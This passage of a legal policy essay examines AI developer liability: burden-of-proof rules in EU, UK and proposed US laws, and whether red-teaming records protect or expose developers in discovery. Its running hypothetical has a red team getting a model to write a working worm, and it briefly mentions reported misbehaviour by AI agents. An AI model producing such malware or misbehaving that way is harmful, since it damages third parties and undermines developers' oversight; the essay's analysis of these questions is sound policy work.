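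The worm company would have to show that existing elicitation methods could not have revealed the problem. A clean test report would not prove this, particularly if the company had skipped fine-tuning. The defence also covers the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a company that ran the model on its own servers would have to consider methods published after release, as it would in a negligence case. Member states may withdraw this defence in some circumstances.

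British workplace law goes further, because it puts the burden on a defendant in a criminal trial. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people's health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence. The accused must prove this on the balance of probabilities, while the prosecution must prove the rest of its case beyond reasonable doubt.

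*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a farm worker who died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned. Nobody knew exactly why it overturned. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had to show only that the employer had not ensured the worker's safety, and did not have to identify what the employer should have done differently. The employer then had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

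The accused must meet a stricter test than Judge Hand's formula. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal said that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a filter would prevent $10 million of expected harm, Hand's formula would not require a company to spend $12 million on it, but the British test might. Foreseeability still matters, because in *R v HTM* (2006) the Court of Appeal allowed an employer to argue that it could not have foreseen an accident, as part of showing that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

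The 1974 Act covers health and safety, so it would not apply to a worm that only destroyed data. But a legislature could write a similar rule requiring AI developers to prove that further testing or better safeguards were not reasonably practicable. This would be difficult to prove if a competitor had already adopted them. Developers would not have to prove that a model lacks a capability, which is impossible.

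### The American proposals of 2026

Three proposals before the US Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. None was law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how much a developer would have to show about what its model can do.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In practice it would have to satisfy the regulator, and unresolved doubt about a capability could delay the release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would presumably need its own reasons to consider a model dangerous before blocking it. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would not have to depend on the developer's account of its tests.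 It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a developer that was sued might gain little by showing that it had believed the model incapable of the action.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis), a model bill for state legislatures drafted by the Future of Life Institute, would still require the plaintiff to prove that the model was defective under existing product liability law. The quality of the developer's capability tests would be one factor in deciding this. But the developer would be responsible for harmful outputs whether or not anyone had foreseen them, and could not use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense.

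The bill shifts the burden of proof to a developer that blames the harm on someone else's change to the model. The developer would have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the change caused the harm and altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any modification the developer should have known that releasing the model would make possible. The exception would therefore rarely help the developer of an open model whose users had removed its safeguards.

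Capability also affects whether the bill covers a model. The bill applies only to models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control, so a developer could argue that its model was too weak to be covered. The bill does not specify who has to prove whether a model is covered, so the plaintiff would probably have to prove that it is. If the harm was serious, the plaintiff could use it as evidence.

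The table compares these rules with ordinary negligence. "Civil standard" means more likely than not.

| Regime | Who has to show it | What they have to show | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Victim | The developer was careless and this caused the harm | Civil standard |
| SB 1047, March 2024 (replaced) | Developer seeking exemption from other duties | The model has no hazardous capability and is not close to one | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" |
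| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Attorney General | The developer broke its duties, such as taking reasonable care | Civil standard |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Provider | The model presents no systemic risks despite its size | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" |
| EU Code of Practice, comparison route | Provider | The model is no riskier than an assessed reference model | No higher benchmark scores beyond a negligible margin, and no foreseeable increase in risk |
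| EU Product Liability Directive | Claimant, helped by presumptions | The product was defective and caused the damage | National civil standard; sometimes only that a defect or causal link is likely |
| The same directive, state-of-knowledge defence | Manufacturer | Nobody could have discovered the defect | Objective scientific and technical knowledge |
| Health and Safety at Work Act, section 40 | Accused | Doing more was not reasonably practicable | Balance of probabilities |
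| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developer | The model should be approved for release | The regulator's approval |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Regulator, presumably | The model is dangerous enough to block | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators, before release | Whether the model is dangerous | The regulator's judgment |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Plaintiff | The model was defective and caused the harm | Civil standard |
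| The same bill, altered models | Developer | Somebody else's unforeseeable change caused the harm | Civil standard |

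## Whether testing protects a developer in court or exposes it

Suppose the worm company's red team gets the model to write a working worm a month before release and writes a report, but the company releases the model without a filter. At trial, the victims would use the report to prove both that the model could write a worm and that the company knew. If the team had never tried, there would be no report, but the victims could argue that a careful company would have tried, since the law can impose a duty to test, as it did on the asbestos makers in *Borel*.

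Both sides in the Raine case already argue about testing. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI answers that it did "thorough testing" and the model passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, which makes their tests central to their defence.

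### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models. The risk of bad publicity already gives any company a commercial reason not to look for dangers in its product and, if it finds one, not to investigate further or tell anyone. Lawsuits strengthen that reason. A company can cite its investigation to show that it took care, but a plaintiff can use the same records to show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation.

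Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods have the same incentives, but regulators can order them to test their products or report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because developers face no comparable requirements. The public also depends heavily on what developers choose to find out, since a few companies have most of the expertise and the newest technology. He considers it plausible that learning more about the risks of the most advanced models is the most urgent task in AI governance, but liability discourages the companies best able to do it.

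He doesn't think strict liability would solve this. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it would still increase what juries award, and evidence of causation would become even more valuable to them. In his example, a developer that publishes a model's weights will have no logs to show that a criminal used the model, so it has a reason to choose that riskier kind of release. A jury might treat that choice as careless under negligence law, but carelessness would not matter to liability under a strict liability rule.

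Legislatures could reduce the problem. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer should pay extra damages if it harms somebody and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or did not employ competent independent investigators. He also suggests that directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe for not having hired such investigators. He doubts that these changes would be enough, because any liability for harm gives a company a reason to avoid evidence of harm. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

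The strength of this incentive depends on how often courts make developers pay for failing to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a model can write a dangerous worm and, if it can, a 5% chance someone uses that ability to do $1 billion of damage. A conclusive test costs $1 million, and a filter that would remove the risk costs $10 million. Testing the model, and adding the filter only if the test finds the ability, costs $3 million on average and prevents $10 million of expected harm.

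If the developer does not test, its expected liability is $2.5 million if victims would win a quarter of the time, which makes not testing cheaper, but $5 million if they would win half the time, which makes testing cheaper. The most expensive option is to test, find the ability and still release the model without the filter. If victims who have the test report as evidence would win 80% of the time, this costs the developer $9 million, even without punitive damages.

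People harmed by an untested model may find it hard to win in court because they have to prove that the missing test would have prevented their injury. Weil argues that this is a serious obstacle, since it is hard to know what a test would have found or whether the developer would have acted on it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the usual rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the injured person would have followed the warning. If courts similarly presumed that a proper test would have found the model's harmful ability, developers would gain much less by not testing.

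Ramakrishnan does not measure how much testing developers have skipped because of liability. Developers clearly do some testing and publish some unwelcome results, including OpenAI's reports of its agents' misbehaviour. The larger effect of liability may be that developers never order some tests or write down some concerns, and outsiders cannot count these omissions.

### Making developers show their tests

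Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, while the developers who could foresee it, with enough time and resources, have the least incentive to try. People predict one another fairly well because they have similar bodies and experiences, but the instincts they rely on mislead them about AI. In one of Rane's examples, an image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise the snow in the background of most of its wolf photographs. Researchers discovered this only by examining the system closely.

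Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaves differently from people and less predictably, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. Regulators would also presume that users will wrongly attribute human qualities to AI, so developers would have to test how people respond to it. A presumption of unpredictability could help a developer argue that a harm was unforeseeable. Rane avoids this by requiring developers to produce evidence about their own systems and leaving those that don't fully exposed to litigation.

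A developer could rebut the presumptions with a published analysis of how the model behaves and fails. It could also offer independent third-party tests on a representative sample of the model's actual uses, with unfavorable results included. Others should be able to check the data and code, though a developer with trade secrets could limit access to trusted outsiders. Anyone using the model for a new purpose would need a further review. Rane would have courts ask who supplied the test data, whether outsiders confirmed that the sample was representative, and whether anyone removed bad results.

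This would work better for the self-driving car and the hiring tool that Rane discusses than for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new uses for such a model. A representative sample would also contain few or no requests for worms, so the worm company would need red-teaming too.

The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish safety reports, so Rane is wrong to say that they publish no testing or behavioural analyses. But outsiders often cannot repeat the tests or see what a company left out, so the checkable data Rane demands would still be useful.

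### When a record helps

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure. They point out that voluntary standards can matter in a negligence case even if no law requires them. Their main example is the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework's guidance on generative AI suggests that developers plan how to halt work on a system that poses unacceptable risks.

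A jury could treat the lack of such a plan as evidence of carelessness, but it would not have to, so the claim that the developer would be liable for any resulting damage is too strong. A developer that had a plan and followed it would have good evidence of care.

They also cite research on nuclear security, based on discussions with judges, lawyers and insurers. It found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. This evidence is useful, but regulators inspect nuclear operators, so it does not show that a company that can choose whether to look for risks would benefit from doing so.

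Much depends on what a company does with a bad result. Suppose its red team finds that the model can write computer worms. If the company adds a filter, tests the filter and records why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable, the red team's report is some of the best evidence of reasonable care it could have. If the company does nothing, the same report could cause it to lose the case.

Unclear results are more awkward. A tester might get code that almost works and ask for two more weeks, and the company might refuse because the launch date is fixed. It may have good reasons, and recording them at the time would protect it somewhat, but the emails will look bad if a worm later does millions of dollars of damage. The company would still be in a stronger position than one that ran no tests, provided the court recognised a duty to test and the victims could show what a test would have found.

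### How test results reach the other side

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In federal court, the documents must relate to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Plaintiffs can ask for emails and chat messages as well as finished reports, and can subpoena outside testers. A judge may order the plaintiffs' lawyers to keep trade secrets confidential, but the lawyers can still use the documents in the case. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

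Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers seeking or giving legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees' answers in a company lawyer's internal investigation, but said that it does not protect the underlying facts. The worm company might therefore be able to withhold a memo in which a tester asked its lawyers about a worm, but the victims' lawyers could still ask the tester under oath whether the model had written a worm.

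A separate rule protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Most red-teaming before release would not qualify, since a developer does it to decide whether and how to release the model. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. The court found that the bank would have obtained a similar report for business reasons anyway.

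Five years earlier, another court had ruled on a breach at the retailer Target, where one team investigated for the company's lawyers while a separate team did the ordinary investigation. The court let Target withhold much of the first team's work. The worm company could set up two teams like this after the worm appeared, but it would have trouble justifying the arrangement for routine tests before release, when it expected no particular lawsuit.

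A developer that relies on its tests in court may also lose privilege over other test results. Judges generally do not let a party present favourable results and claim privilege over unfavourable ones on the same subject. The developer should therefore expect the plaintiffs to ask for all of its test results.

Some companies have asked for a wider privilege covering candid reviews of their own safety. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to apply one to routine pre-accident safety reviews. It reasoned that companies already have strong incentives to conduct such reviews, especially to avoid lawsuits, and that the risk of a plaintiff seeing the reviews would rarely lead companies to cut back on them. Ramakrishnan expects lawsuits to have nearly the opposite effect on AI developers. The court's reasoning is more convincing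 for a slippery staircase, which a company can repair cheaply, than for a dangerous model ability that might force the company to delay a launch.

Federal law does protect improvements made after an injury. If the worm company adds a filter after the attack, the victims generally cannot use the filter to prove that the company was careless. But courts have often refused to extend this protection to the investigation that led to the improvement.

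### What each remedy does to the incentive

Legislatures could create a privilege for test results. Congress created a similar privilege for medicine in 2005, which protects information that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations but not patients' original medical records. An equivalent rule for AI might protect a developer's analysis but let plaintiffs obtain the raw test logs. Developers would then have less reason to fear writing candid analysis, but victims would need experts to interpret the logs.

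Mandatory testing stops developers from choosing not to look for harms. Illinois moved in this direction in July 2026. Its new safety law requires large developers to hire an independent party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

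A compliance audit does not test what a model can do. A developer with a duty to test also has a reason to choose easy tests, unless someone checks their quality.

Other bills would protect developers from liability in return for safety measures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would cover harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would be protected if it had published and followed a safety protocol, had published a report summarising its test results, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill sets no minimum standard for the tests. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

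This bill could give developers more reason to avoid looking for dangers. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that ran the weak tests in its own protocol and found nothing would be hard to call reckless, but one that looked harder, found a danger and released the model anyway could lose its protection. Under negligence law, the first developer could be liable for a danger it should have known about. The worm's victims could still sue for negligence because their losses are well below $1 billion.

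The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would instead have the attorney general license independent organisations to verify that AI systems control particular risks. If one of those risks led a verified system to injure somebody or damage property, the court would presume the developer was not liable. To overcome the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the injury was caused by misconduct specified in the bill, including recklessness, misleading the verifier, and failing to tell it about newly identified risks.

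A developer would therefore have reason to share what it found, since it could lose its protection by hiding a known risk. The bill gives it less reason to search for risks that the verifier has not asked about. The verifier has a strong reason to ask, because the attorney general must revoke its licence if a verified system causes a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the attorney general first lets it correct the problem. But even careful tests miss some risks, so good verifiers could lose their licences too.

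California considered two versions of this exchange. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a March 2025 version of SB 813 that gave developers civil immunity if a private body had certified their model. By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), certification created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Full immunity would let a developer investigate without fear of lawsuits but give it less reason to fix what it found. Under a rebuttable presumption, victims could still use an internal warning that the developer had ignored as evidence against the developer.

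Governor Newsom signed a later version of SB 813 in September 2026, along with a law creating a registry of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework for independent verifiers as voluntary. In August, BSA, a software trade association, had objected that the bill could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". Such an expectation might improve developers' incentives, because a developer that skipped an audit its competitors had passed would have to explain why to a jury.

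Independent evaluators help most if the developer cannot choose what they look for or keep their findings secret. A developer that expects to fail will stay out of a voluntary scheme unless the legal protection is valuable enough. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. If Congress required outside testing and left negligence law in place, a developer could no longer benefit from not knowing what its model can do, and it would still have to pay damages if it carelessly ignored the testers' findings.
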